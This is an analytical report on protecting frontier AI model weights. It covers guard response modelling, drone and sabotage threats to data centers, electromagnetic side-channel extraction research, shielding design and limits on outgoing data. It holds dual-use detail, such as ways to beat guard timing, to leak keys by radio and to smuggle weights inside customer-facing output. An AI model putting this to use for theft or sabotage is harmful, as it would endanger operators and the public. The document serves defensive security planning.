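Sasser's example shows how a site can have excellent sensors and still be badly protected. A saboteur climbs a fence at a nuclear facility and goes through two locked doors. The door sensors detect 97 percent of intruders, but the one on the outer door reacts only after the saboteur is through it. Only 3.6 minutes of delay remain at that point, and the guards need 4 minutes to respond. Interrupting the saboteur therefore depends almost entirely on a camera in the yard that detects 30 percent of intruders. With communication working 90 percent of the time, the formula gives a 35 percent chance of interruption. A camera that detects 80 percent raises this to 75 percent. Keeping the original camera but making the inner door hold for one more minute raises it to about 87 percent, because the alarm from the outer door then usually comes in time.

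The exercise in *Path Analysis* has a similar result. Guards who respond in 146 seconds have a 54 percent chance of interrupting a saboteur. Cutting the response to 90 seconds raises the chance to 88 percent, and two more minutes of delay at the target raise it to 99 percent. After that, adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence makes no visible difference.

For an AI site, these results favor on-site guards and strong barriers close to the racks. A second fence is less useful once the site reliably detects people at the first. The light plasterboard walls that the SCIF rules permit would need reinforcement to provide the 4 minutes assumed here.

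P(I) only covers the guards' arrival. The model assumes the guards can at least delay the intruders until reinforcements come. *Path Analysis* multiplies P(I) by the chance that the guards win the confrontation. If that chance is 60 percent, a P(I) of 0.95 gives an overall effectiveness of 57 percent. Two unarmed guards facing a trained team would probably do worse. In the Chicago robbery that RAND describes, the attackers overpowered the guard.

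The calculation also covers only one route. The US government's description of a later PC version, *Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, specifies a single path, so the analyst has to repeat the calculation for the roof, the loading dock and any tunnel large enough to crawl through. An intruder who reaches the roof without crossing the fence avoids one of the two useful sensors, and the probability of timely detection falls from 0.99 to 0.90. The operator should judge the building by its weakest route, because a professional attacker will look for it.

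### The thief's way out

Guards have longer to stop a theft than an act of sabotage because the thief still has to leave with the drive. In the version of the Sandia exercise where the thief takes nuclear fuel, leaving the site adds 140 seconds. If the thief in the rack example needs 3 minutes to get back to the fence, the guards have 6 minutes after the rack alarm, one more than they need. The rack alarm then counts as a third useful sensor, which raises the chance of timely detection from 0.99 to 0.999.

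That improvement depends on the thief having to carry the drive out on foot. A bare 2-terabyte solid-state drive can weigh about 10 grams, so a thief can throw it over the fence to an accomplice or attach it to a small drone. If getting the drive out takes less than 2 minutes, the alarm at the rack again comes too late. A thief who wants the key can send its 32 bytes by radio almost instantly if the building's shielding lets the signal through, and a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out.

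The operator should therefore require guards to arrive before a thief reaches the drives or keys, and treat the time the thief needs to leave as a reserve. Guards who arrive late can still use that time if they first close the gates and surround the building, rather than all running to the rack.

### Insiders and covert entry

Sasser includes insiders among the adversaries the model can analyze, but insiders are very hard to detect or delay. A valid badge opens the doors without setting off an alarm and reduces the delay to the time needed to walk through them, so thicker walls don't help. If each of the two useful sensors has a 5 percent chance of detecting that an authorized visit is a crime, the chance of timely detection is about 10 percent.

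A covert intruder may have disabled the sensors or the alarm line beforehand. Each term in the formula includes the chance of an alarm, so if all those chances are zero, P(I) is zero no matter how long the walls delay the intruder. An OC5 attacker can also wait for a night when a sensor is under repair, so average detection rates overstate the chance of detecting one.

The security model also works only if the attack has a definite end. Someone who plants a device during a repair leaves the building without any stolen data, and the theft may begin months later. To prevent this, the operator has to rely on escorts, inspections and limits on what one person can do. A larger site with a better fence does little to strengthen these measures.

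### Break-ins and bombs

Most publicly known break-ins at data centers have been thefts of hardware. In London in 2007, men dressed as police officers entered a Verizon data center, tied up the staff and took computer equipment. In Iceland, thieves stole about 600 cryptocurrency-mining computers from several sites in 2017 and 2018, and police arrested a security guard along with the other suspects. In both cases, stricter procedures for guards were a more obvious remedy than a stronger fence. Guards should call the police station before opening the gate to unexpected officers, and no single guard should be able to both let a truck in and turn off the alarm.

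Seth Pendley, a Texas man, pleaded guilty in 2021 to planning to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. The FBI stopped him because the person he asked for explosives was working undercover. This was one failed plot, but it shows that an individual with a political grievance may target a data center, which is a reason to include vehicle barriers even if the operator doesn't expect a state to attack.

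### The strikes on Amazon's cloud in 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. The strikes came during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

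Amazon confirmed direct hits on the two UAE sites, while the drone in Bahrain landed nearby. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and in some cases water used to fight the fires did further damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AP noted that the sites' guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders and can't stop missiles.

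AWS groups its data centers into availability zones, each with its own power, cooling and network. A region has at least three zones, separated by some distance but all within 100 kilometers of each other, and should keep running if one zone fails. The March attack took offline two of the three UAE zones and one in Bahrain. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that disruption to a second Bahrain zone in April made that whole region unavailable. AWS said the damage exceeded what its services across several zones "are designed to withstand".

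Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* also describes a cruise-missile strike on the Bahrain site months after the war began, and a claim by Iranian state media that the facility had been "destroyed". The Reuters account of Amazon's status update does not give a cause for the April disruption, so the state media claim deserves caution.

In September, AWS gave up on restoring access to the Bahrain region and one of the UAE zones. Most customers in Bahrain had already moved because AWS advised them to leave after the first strike. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quotes a statement that most customers in the UAE recovered by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that other customers lost data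 permanently in both countries.

None of these reports describes stolen data. For owners of model weights, the direct risk they show is loss of availability. Owners can reduce much of that risk at low cost by keeping an encrypted copy outside the region, with the key shares also stored elsewhere. Such a copy would have survived everything that happened in the Gulf. Many cloud customers have far more data than they can easily move, but a 2-terabyte model fits on one drive.

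A strike can still lead to a theft because it opens walls, sets off every alarm at once and brings in unvetted firefighters and salvage crews. The accelerators lose the weights when the power fails, but a drive can survive in the rubble. The operator should encrypt every drive for this reason as well, and count the drives as soon as it is safe to enter.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain facility because AWS hosts US military work there. Amazon declined to comment on that. If the stated reason is true, close cooperation with a government brings a risk of physical attack. A classified contract may give an AI company access to better vetting, but it may also make its building a military target.

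### Drones and hardened sites

A small drone can photograph the guards' routine, put a listening device on the roof or carry away a stolen drive. It can fly over the fence in seconds, so the protection has to be at the building. The roof needs its own sensors, hatches as strong as the doors, and regular inspections for things that shouldn't be there. In the United States, private companies generally have no legal authority to jam a drone or shoot it down, but guards can watch it, record it and look for the pilot.

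The delay in the earlier calculation hardly matters against an armed drone. A drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour covers 10 kilometers in 200 seconds. If the operator gets a warning at that distance, it has time to move people to shelter and erase the keys in the machines, but not to move any racks. Stopping the drone requires air defense, which only a government can provide.

The UAE's largest AI project may become the first to treat this as a design requirement. It was originally planned as a 5-gigawatt, 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI and Nvidia among the partners. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video of what they claimed was the site of Stargate UAE, the first part of the project. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cited six unnamed people who said the country was revising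 the plan. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*.

The measures under consideration include interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Officials are also considering underground or mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The Emirati developer, G42, told Reuters that work was going as planned and that it continually reviews the details, so none of these changes is certain.

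Underground construction would protect weights well against drones and leave burglars very few ways in. But the building must still release its heat, and the cooling towers, transformers and cable entrances remain at the surface. An attacker can stop the machines by damaging this equipment, without reaching the machines themselves.

### Sabotage through shared power, cooling and fire systems

A saboteur can choose the easiest part of the building to damage, which is rarely the machines that hold the weights. If 20 cubic meters of water circulate in the cooling system of a 12-megawatt hall and the chillers stop while the pumps keep running, the water warms by 10 degrees in about 70 seconds. The accelerators then slow down or shut off to avoid damage. A fairly cheap defense is a tank of roughly 260 cubic meters of cool water, which can keep the hall running without chillers for 15 minutes,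 long enough for backup chillers to start.

Electrical equipment can take much longer to replace. In 2013, attackers cut telephone cables near a substation at Metcalf, California, then fired on the substation with rifles. They disabled 17 transformers and caused more than $15 million in damage, though the power company avoided a large blackout by using other routes. The fence did not delay the attackers because they fired from outside it. Solid walls around the transformers would block the line of sight, and a second supply from a different substation would keep the site running if the first one failed.

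Sharing these systems lets an attacker affect the weights from a less protected part of the site. If an ordinary hall and a Weight Enclave have separate doors and guards but use the same chillers, anyone who can stop the hall's chillers can also stop the enclave. The computer that controls pumps, valves and fans is a particular risk, because its maker often maintains it over the internet. An owner who fears sabotage should at least give the enclave its own controller with no outside connection, and valves that can cut the enclave off from the shared pipes.

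*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling and power systems before they are installed. Buyers check accelerators more carefully than pumps, yet a hidden fault in 50 identical pumps could stop the whole site on a day the attacker chooses. Using two manufacturers limits that damage but requires more spare parts and more visiting technicians.

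Fire systems are the hardest to separate, because the law requires them and firefighters need to control them. A battery fire in September 2025 at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon shut down more than 600 public systems and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup elsewhere. A saboteur could try to cause the same damage or merely trigger the sprinklers. The operator can keep the batteries in a separate structure, divide the hall with fire walls, and use sprinklers that release water only when a detector senses a fire and heat opens the sprinkler head.

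Many acts of sabotage would look like ordinary breakdowns. Pumps fail and batteries catch fire on their own, so an attacker who causes one failure a month may delay a training run for a long time before anyone suspects sabotage. Operators have a better chance of noticing the pattern if they keep the broken parts and have an independent examiner inspect them.

Comer and Young's design for a site that faces a state attacker reduces the incentive for sabotage. The site tolerates delays and interruptions, accepts only restricted physical inputs and keeps very few people on site. A day without cooling would harm it much less than it would harm a facility that has to answer customers within seconds. The design suits some internal research better than a commercial service.

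### One building or several

One site is easier to guard than several. A guard post staffed around the clock takes just over five full-time employees, so a site with 12 posts needs about 62 guards, and three such sites need about 185. Each site also needs its own cleared technicians, escorts and inspections. Few people qualify for the highest clearance, so an operator with three sites may have to lower the standard to fill the posts.

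More sites with usable weights also give a thief more chances. If each has a 1 percent chance of a successful theft in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft is 1 percent with one site and almost 3 percent with three. Extra sites can reduce the risk of losing every copy to sabotage or war, but the benefit is much smaller if one event can destroy them all. If each of three sites had an independent 1 percent chance of destruction in a year, the chance of losing all three that year would be one in a million. The Gulf strikes show why that figure is far too optimistic. If there is a 1-in-200 chance of a war that destroys all three, the risk of losing everything is about 1 in 200, and independent losses add almost nothing to it.

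Distance therefore has to match the event that the owner fears.

| Event | Two rooms in one building | Two buildings on one campus | Two sites within 100 km | Two sites in distant regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | Smoke or water may affect both | Usually affects one | Affects one | Affects one |
| Failure of a shared substation | Stops both without backup power | Stops both without backup power | Often stops one | Stops one |
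| Evacuation of the site | Empties both | May empty both | Empties one | Empties one |
| Sustained air attack | May destroy both | May destroy both | May destroy both | Probably destroys one |

Two buildings on one campus can be a useful compromise against burglars and fires, but only if they are really separate. In 2021 a fire at the French cloud company OVHcloud's Strasbourg site destroyed one building and damaged another. The company had to shut down the whole site, and some customers who kept their backups there lost them too. If the SL5 draft eventually requires building-level separation, it should specify separate power, cooling, fire systems and controls as well as separate walls.

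Operators are limited in how far they can spread the most demanding AI work across sites. *Guerre en Iran*, an article in the French technology publication Clubic, explains that splitting a training cluster reduces performance and adds time and expense, because the chips have to exchange data quickly. The article gives no measurements, but the explanation fits the SL5 draft's rule that each Weight Enclave stays in a single facility. Serving a finished model is easier to divide because each site can answer requests on its own, but every site then holds a running copy that a thief might reach.

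A company that trains a frontier model can keep the running weights in one heavily guarded building and store encrypted backups in another region, with the keys somewhere else. The backup site needs much less guarding, because a thief there could not read the weights without the keys. A strike on the main building would still destroy expensive hardware and stop the work, but the company would keep the model. To resume quickly, it would also need spare accelerators in a second building that already meets the same security rules. Leaving them idle would be expensive. If the company uses them for less sensitive work, it must inspect and clean them before the weights arrive, and the recovery plan should include time for that.

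## Shielding against electromagnetic leakage

A running server gives off radio signals that vary with the data it processes. These signals pass through walls, so someone with a suitable receiver in the next room may be able to learn part of that data even if guards keep them away from the racks. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and prevention of such leaks. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against them except for classified work.

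An eavesdropper could be after the weights, the keys that decrypt them, or the model's architecture, which is the number, type and size of its layers. The amount of data the attacker has to collect differs enormously among these three, so the amount of shielding the owner needs does too.

### How running equipment leaks

When a bit in a chip switches between 0 and 1, a small current flows, and the changing current produces an electromagnetic field. The chip's clock signal acts like a radio station's carrier wave, and the chip's computations make it stronger or weaker. At 5 gigahertz, the wave has a wavelength of 6 centimeters and easily passes through the gaps around an ordinary locked door.

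Signals also leave through cables and pipes. A chip draws more current when its workload rises, and these changes in current travel back along the power cable. Pipes and network cables near the machine can pick up its radio signals and carry them out of the room.

Sound carries less information, but it can be enough to recover an encryption key, because electronic parts vibrate slightly as the current through them changes. In 2013, Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered a 4,096-bit key from a laptop within an hour by recording the sound it made. One version of the attack used a microphone 4 meters away. The noise in a server hall would probably make this harder. Temperature takes seconds to change, so it can show how busy a machine is but very little about the data being processed.

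To get a secret number out of such a signal, an attacker compares predictions with measurements. A neural network multiplies inputs by weights and keeps a running total:

new total = old total + weight × input

An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values. An attacker who knows the inputs can predict how many bits in the total would change for each value. Over many thousands of measurements, the predictions for the correct value usually match the measurements best.

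### What experiments have recovered

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extracted weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. The attack required opening the device and holding a probe close to the chip. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, improved the method and applied it to tensor cores, the specialized circuits that do most of the computation in current AI chips. They needed a few hundred thousand measurements per weight, where BarraCUDA had needed millions. They also tested the attack from one meter away on a language model running on a consumer graphics card behind glass. In that test, they assumed seven neighboring weights were already known and ranked 5,106 candidates for the eighth. The correct value ranked first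 for one of the three weights they report, fifth for another and twelfth for the last. They say this attack is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it.

A model's architecture is much easier to recover than its weights. The induction sensor in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) had to be within millimeters of the graphics card's power cable. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSpy, an attack that works from up to 6 meters away with equipment that fits in a backpack. TPUXtract, from North Carolina State University, recovers layer settings from Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator, with a probe over the chip. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is a later effort to add protection to that chip.

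| Attack | Target and distance | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, probe at the chip | 10 days, then 6 minutes of analysis per weight | 9,564 parameters of an image model that has millions |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, probe at the chip | 1 day, then 5 minutes per weight | 316 parameters |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano, probe at the chip | 100,000 to 300,000 measurements per weight on average | All 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer model |
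| Kraken | RTX 4090 running a model with 1 billion parameters, 1 meter | 2 million measurements | Single weights, with the neighboring ones assumed known |
| TPUXtract | Edge TPU, probe at the chip | Repeated runs of the model | Layer settings, with a reported accuracy above 99 percent |
| ModelSpy | Five consumer graphics cards, normally 1 meter | 0.12 seconds on average | Architecture: 97.6 percent accuracy for layers, 94 percent for their settings |

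ModelSpy assigns 97.6 percent of the moments in the signal to the right type of layer. The list of layers it produces is less accurate, needing about 14 corrections per 100 layers, but is still useful. When Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four image models from the signals and trained them on the original data, the copies came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. Through a concrete wall, the attack still labeled 96 percent of the signal correctly.

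Stealing a frontier model's weights this way would be much harder. At BarraCUDA's six minutes per weight, analyzing a trillion weights would take one computer 11 million years. The work is easy to divide, but a million computers would still need 11 years. Collecting the signals would be harder than analyzing them, because the Orin Nano has eight processing blocks, while a large accelerator has more than a hundred, and a frontier model is spread over many accelerators. BarraCUDA suggests that an attacker might need several probes to cover one large chip.

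The attacker also has to know what the model is calculating. Horvath and Shumailov's team simplified its attack on the small model by choosing inputs that set most of the terms to zero. The team says this doesn't work against language models. A busy server also mixes requests from many users, most of whom the attacker doesn't know.

One more realistic case is a company that adapts a freely available model with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. An attacker can download the original and needs to extract only the additions. This does not apply to a developer that keeps the whole model secret.

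None of these experiments used a data center accelerator. Xiao and colleagues left the study of models that run on several graphics cards to future work. Thousands of accelerators in one hall would probably mask much of each other's signal, but chips working in sync on the same model could reinforce it.

### Why a key is the easier target

A 256-bit key is too long to guess all at once, but a leaking signal may let an attacker guess it one byte at a time. Each of the 32 bytes has 256 possible values, which leaves only 8,192 candidates to test. Guessing a trillion 16-bit weights one at a time would mean testing about 65 quadrillion candidates, 8 trillion times as many. RAND's example of researchers who recovered keys from outside the room is therefore more worrying than anything in the table.

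The machine that loads the model is more exposed than the hardware security module (HSM) that holds the master key. The standard cipher, AES, works on blocks of 16 bytes, so decrypting a 2-terabyte model with one data key uses that key 125 billion times, and an attacker could measure the leakage each time. Fast processors handle many blocks at once, which makes the individual uses hard to tell apart. An operator could also encrypt each megabyte with its own key, which would cut this to 62,500 uses per key but leave two million keys to manage. Another defense, masking, mixes random numbers into the calculation so that the chip's power draw no longer matches the attacker's predictions. Masking slows the chip, so it is much more practical for keys than for a whole AI model.

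Malicious software can make the leak worse by varying a machine's workload to transmit data. At 100 bits per second, a 256-bit key takes less than 3 seconds to send and a 2-terabyte model takes about 5,000 years. A weak shield could therefore be enough to protect the weights alone, but a shield that protects the keys has to stop even a very slow and faint signal.

### Decibels, distance and time

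Engineers measure how much a shield weakens a signal, its attenuation, in decibels (dB):

attenuation = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield / power with the shield)

Every 10 dB reduces the power by another factor of ten. In open space, power falls with the square of the distance, so moving the receiver away has an equivalent in decibels:

attenuation from distance = 20 × log₁₀(new distance / old distance)

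An attacker can compensate for a weak signal by recording the same operation many times and averaging the results. Averaging reduces the random noise but not the signal, so ten times as many recordings make up for at most 10 dB of signal loss.

| Attenuation | Power that remains | Same effect as multiplying the distance by | Recordings needed to make up for it, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | One tenth | 3.2 | 10 |
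| 20 dB | One hundredth | 10 | 100 |
| 60 dB | One millionth | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 100 dB | One ten-billionth | 100,000 | 10 billion |

If a foreign intelligence service had equipment 30 dB better than ModelSpy's, its range would be about 190 meters instead of 6. A company with a 12-hectare site and a fence 100 meters from the building could move the fence out to 200 meters, which would increase the site to 30 hectares and gain 6 dB. Or it could add a 60 dB shield, which would cut the range to about 19 centimeters. To gain 60 dB from distance alone, the fence would have to be 100 kilometers away.

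Distance is also unreliable protection because small improvements in equipment can greatly extend an attack's range. ModelSpy identified layers with 87 percent accuracy at 5 meters but only 42 percent at 7, although the signal there is just 3 dB weaker. A better antenna easily makes up for that difference, and in a preliminary test with a dish antenna the attack worked from more than 10 meters away. The published ranges depend on the equipment researchers used, so they are not safe distances.

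Shielding may need to exceed 60 dB because an attacker can recover a weakened signal by averaging many recordings. ModelSpy needs 0.12 seconds of signal, so a million repetitions would take 33 hours, which is feasible for someone who rents the office next door. Ten billion would take 38 years. These times assume that the recordings line up perfectly, which is the best case for the attacker, but they suggest that 60 dB may not be enough against a patient state.

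### Shielding the rack, the room or the site

The draft SL5 Standard requires shielded racks in its Weight Enclaves and radio shielding around every Red Zone. The racks must meet NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification for shielded enclosures. Manufacturers usually describe it as requiring about 100 dB of attenuation for radio waves up to 10 gigahertz, and less for slowly changing magnetic fields, which pass through thin metal more easily.

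A continuous steel sheet can fairly easily provide 100 dB of shielding, but openings reduce this because an enclosure shields only about as well as its worst leak. If the walls let through a ten-billionth of the signal power and a worn door seal lets through a millionth, the enclosure provides about 60 dB.

Doors are the first part of a shielded enclosure to wear out. A shielded door has springy metal fingers or a conductive gasket that must touch the frame along the door's entire edge. Dirt, paint or a few bent fingers can open a gap, and a 5-gigahertz signal passes through a gap 3 centimeters long with almost no weakening. An open door also provides no shielding. Every repair to a shielded rack requires opening the shield, so the operator has to erase the keys and stop the machines first. A shielded room can stay shielded as people come and go if both doors of its mantrap are shielded,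 because one of them is always closed.

A cooling pipe can act as a tunnel for radio waves. A hollow metal tube blocks waves below a cutoff frequency, which for a round tube filled with air is

cutoff in gigahertz = 17.6 / width in centimeters

The 5-centimeter pipe that cools one rack blocks only signals below its cutoff of 3.5 gigahertz, so a 5-gigahertz signal gets through. Channels 1 centimeter wide and 4 centimeters long weaken signals up to 10 gigahertz by about 100 dB. It takes 25 of these channels to match the area of the rack's pipe, and 1,600 to match the 40-centimeter main pipe of a 12-megawatt room. Water lowers the cutoff by a factor of up to nine, although it also absorbs some of the signal, so inspectors should test the shield with the pipes full. A heat exchanger built into the wall may be simpler, since its metal plates can be part of the shield while heat passes through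 them.

Glass fiber is the easiest thing to bring through a shield because it doesn't conduct electricity. It needs only a narrow metal tube, as long as installers remove any metal armor from the cable. Shielding each rack separately takes many more of these tubes than shielding the whole room. If each of the 72 accelerators in a rack has one link to the rest of the cluster, 100 shielded racks have 7,200 links that pass through a shield. If the room is shielded instead, nearly all of those links stay inside it.

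Every power cable needs a filter that passes the mains frequency of 50 or 60 hertz and blocks higher frequencies. A 120-kilowatt rack on a 415-volt supply draws about 167 amperes per phase, which one large filter can handle. A room with 100 racks draws 16,700 amperes per phase, or about 42 feeds of 400 amperes each. Filters don't hide slow changes, such as the rise and fall in power between training steps, so anyone who can measure the site's supply could see when the company is training a model. Batteries between the grid and the hall can smooth these changes, which is part of what the draft means by dedicated power conditioning.

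The remaining option is a controlled site with no special shielding, where the owner relies on distance and searches the surrounding land for receivers.

| | Shielded racks | Shielded room | Controlled site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver hidden in the hall | Stops it while the doors are closed | No effect | No effect |
| Receiver elsewhere in the building | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Receiver outside the fence | Stops it | Stops it | Depends on the distance and the equipment |
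| Cables and pipes that leave the area | Filters and narrow channels at every rack | Filters and narrow channels at the wall | Can carry signals past the fence unless filtered |
| How protection degrades | Frequent repairs wear out the seals, and a technician may close a door badly | Rust, worn door seals, and new holes that someone forgets to treat | A new neighbor, a better antenna or a drone |

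A room shield is the best choice for protecting most of a large hall, because it has a few doors instead of hundreds and the cables between racks need no treatment. Shielded racks are better where the enclave shares a hall with other equipment, or where the owner worries about a visitor leaving a receiver behind. Either type of shield can fail without any visible sign while the machines inside keep running normally. The operator should therefore measure the attenuation with a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, then repeat the test every year and after any work on the walls, pipes or cables.

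### What the SL5 draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues don't say which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone should belong to. TEMPEST zones match the protection of equipment to how close an eavesdropper could get. RF Essentials, an engineering website, describes a range from Zone A, where an eavesdropper could be less than 20 meters away, to Zone C, where the distance is 100 meters or more. GIAC's *An Introduction to TEMPEST* calls the zone system cheaper than full certification but somewhat less secure.

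The zone classification should depend on the site, because the draft allows Red Zones in city offices as well as remote data centers. With the same equipment, a neighbor 1 meter behind an office wall receives a signal 40 dB stronger than someone 100 meters from a data center. The operator should review the classification whenever the neighbors change. For locations outside New Zealand, GCSB's *Emanation Security Threat Assessments* similarly calls for a current threat assessment of fixed sites and deployed military platforms, which it describes as more vulnerable.

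The draft also leaves open whether racks need the full NSA 94-106 attenuation or a reduced level. That probably depends on the room. Cutting the intelligence service's range in the earlier example from 190 meters to 10 centimeters, so that a receiver has to be practically touching the rack, takes about 66 dB. This figure is rough because the distance formula is unreliable so close to the source. If the room adds another 60 dB, the total attenuation for a receiver outside is well over 100 dB. A reduced specification therefore looks adequate for racks in a well-shielded room, while racks in an unshielded hall should meet the full one.

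The draft's choice of reference documents also needs work. It cites TEMPEST/1-92 for building Red Zones, but that document's title describes laboratory tests. TEMPEST/2-95 covers how to install equipment that handles secret information near equipment that handles ordinary information. The draft doesn't cite the US Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001), which put that guidance into practice. Many of the exact limits are classified, so a private company may have to design a shield without knowing the limits a government inspector would apply.

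Thiergart and colleagues updated the standard on June 4, 2026, but the SL5 Task Force's *Open questions* still lists both the zone and the rack attenuation. Measuring the emissions from a full rack of data center accelerators, with its doors open and closed, would help settle both.

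## Air gaps, one-way links and limits on data leaving

Guards, walls and shielding don't stop the weights from leaving over a network cable. A 100-gigabit fiber link, common in data centers, can move a 2-terabyte model in under three minutes. The operator therefore has to decide what data may cross the boundary by cable, in which direction and how fast.

The strictest option is an air gap, with no network connection between the protected systems and outside networks. The draft SL5 Standard requires one around the SL5 Network. But researchers and AI agents elsewhere in that network have to use the models in the Weight Enclaves, so each enclave needs some connection to the rest of the network. Thiergart and colleagues let code and requests in and results out and rely on a hardware cap on the outgoing data rate to keep the weights inside.

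### What has to cross the boundary

How much data must cross the boundary depends on where the operator draws it and what the machines are doing. If a finished model fits in one rack, only requests and software have to enter that rack, and only answers and logs have to leave. Training needs far more traffic between racks, so a limit low enough to stop a theft would also stop the training. If each of a rack's 72 accelerators has a 400-gigabit-per-second link to the rest of the cluster, the rack can send out 2 terabytes in about 0.6 seconds.

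| Boundary | What crosses it in normal work | Whether an output limit can work |
|---|---|---|
| One rack serving a finished model | Requests, answers, logs, software | Yes, for a service with few users |
| One rack in a training cluster | Updates to the weights, often many times a minute | No |
| A room with the whole cluster and its storage | Requests, answers, logs, training data, new code | Yes, if the output is small compared with the model |
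| A building with the cluster and the researchers' offices | The same, except for whatever people read and process indoors | Yes, and the limit can be lower |

RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL4 allows the protected area to be anything from one device to a whole data center, with the company's offices outside. Less data has to leave a larger area, but more people and computers inside it can copy the weights at full speed. In a building-sized enclave, a dishonest employee could fill a drive at a desk in minutes, and the operator would depend on the search at the exit to find it.

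Operators can also overlook cables that have nothing to do with the model. Cooling controllers, power meters, door locks and fire alarms all send data, often to a control room elsewhere or to the manufacturer. RAND recounts that attackers got into the network of Target, an American retailer, through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. Any limit on outgoing data has to cover the total sent over all such cables.

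### How long a copy takes

The time a thief needs to copy a model over a cable is

copying time = size in bits / rate in bits per second

A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits. Transferring it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief may not need all 16 trillion bits. RAND points out that models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, so a thief could copy a quarter of each 16-bit number. Many frontier models are also mixtures of experts, which use only part of the model for each token, and RAND thinks that stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model might give the thief dangerous capabilities. Together, these two reductions would cut the data to steal from 2 terabytes to 125 gigabytes.

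| Outgoing rate | Time for 2 TB | Time for 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days |
| 50 GB a month, RAND's limit for an isolated network at SL5 | 3.3 years | 2.5 months |
| 5 percent of the model a year, RAND's example for SL4 | 20 years | 15 months |
| 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example for one server at SL3 | 570 years | 36 years |

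The SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit for any model smaller than 12 terabytes, but SL5 includes all the SL4 measures, so the SL4 limit still applies to network connections. For a 2-terabyte model, those connections may carry only 8.3 gigabytes a month, and the rest of the 50 gigabytes allowed under SL5 has to leave on physical media.

A patient state could wait fifteen months, so the annual 5 percent limit should be based on the size of the smallest useful copy. RAND recommends assuming that this effective size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size, which here gives 200 gigabytes. The limit would then be 10 gigabytes a year, and even the 125-gigabyte copy would take more than 12 years to send out.

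Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales" but list the exact thresholds as an open question. One reasonable approach is to base the limit on how long the model will be worth stealing. If that is three years, a limit of about 10 kilobits per second keeps a thief from extracting even the smaller copy in time. The operator would have to lower the limit if someone found a way to compress models further.

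### When the answers outweigh the model

An output limit works only if the model is much larger than the output the service has to send, which isn't the case for a popular commercial service. Suppose a service emits one million tokens per second at 16 bits each, enough to distinguish 65,536 tokens. At that rate of 16 megabits per second, its ordinary output could carry a 2-terabyte model in 11.6 days, or 125 gigabytes in 17 hours. Over a year, the service sends out 63 terabytes, more than 30 times the size of the model.

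To use this route, an attacker needs both malicious code running next to the weights and customer accounts that receive the altered answers. If those accounts get 1 percent of the output, the full copy takes a little over three years and the smaller one takes 72 days. The attacker doesn't have to break through the boundary, because the stolen data leaves in the answers the operator sends to paying customers.

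The SL5 draft's cap is based on the assumption that protected models are "substantially larger" than the output that has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say that operators whose models don't meet this condition need alternative controls, but they don't name any. RAND's 5 percent limit would allow a 2-terabyte model to emit about 1,600 tokens per second. That is enough for roughly 30 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens per second each, which might suit a small research team but not a public product.

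The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought a company could adopt them without much inconvenience. Others said they don't work and would severely harm legitimate use. At least one developer, Anthropic, has since adopted a form of output limit.

The two sides may have had different uses in mind. RAND estimates that a person reads no more than about 100 bits per second. If 1,000 researchers each read model output at that speed for 2,000 hours a year, together they need 90 gigabytes, just under the 5 percent limit for a 2-terabyte model. A fairly strict limit therefore leaves enough room for people reading text, but not for a service with millions of customers.

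AI agents doing research are the difficult case, and they are the use for which the SL5 draft is mainly intended. Agents write far more than people can read, and other machines use much of what they write. Thiergart and colleagues propose several ways to send less of it out of the enclave:

- remove the model's "thinking", the intermediate reasoning that often makes up most of its output;
- combine results inside the enclave and send out a summary;
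- send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and let less capable models outside do the detailed work.

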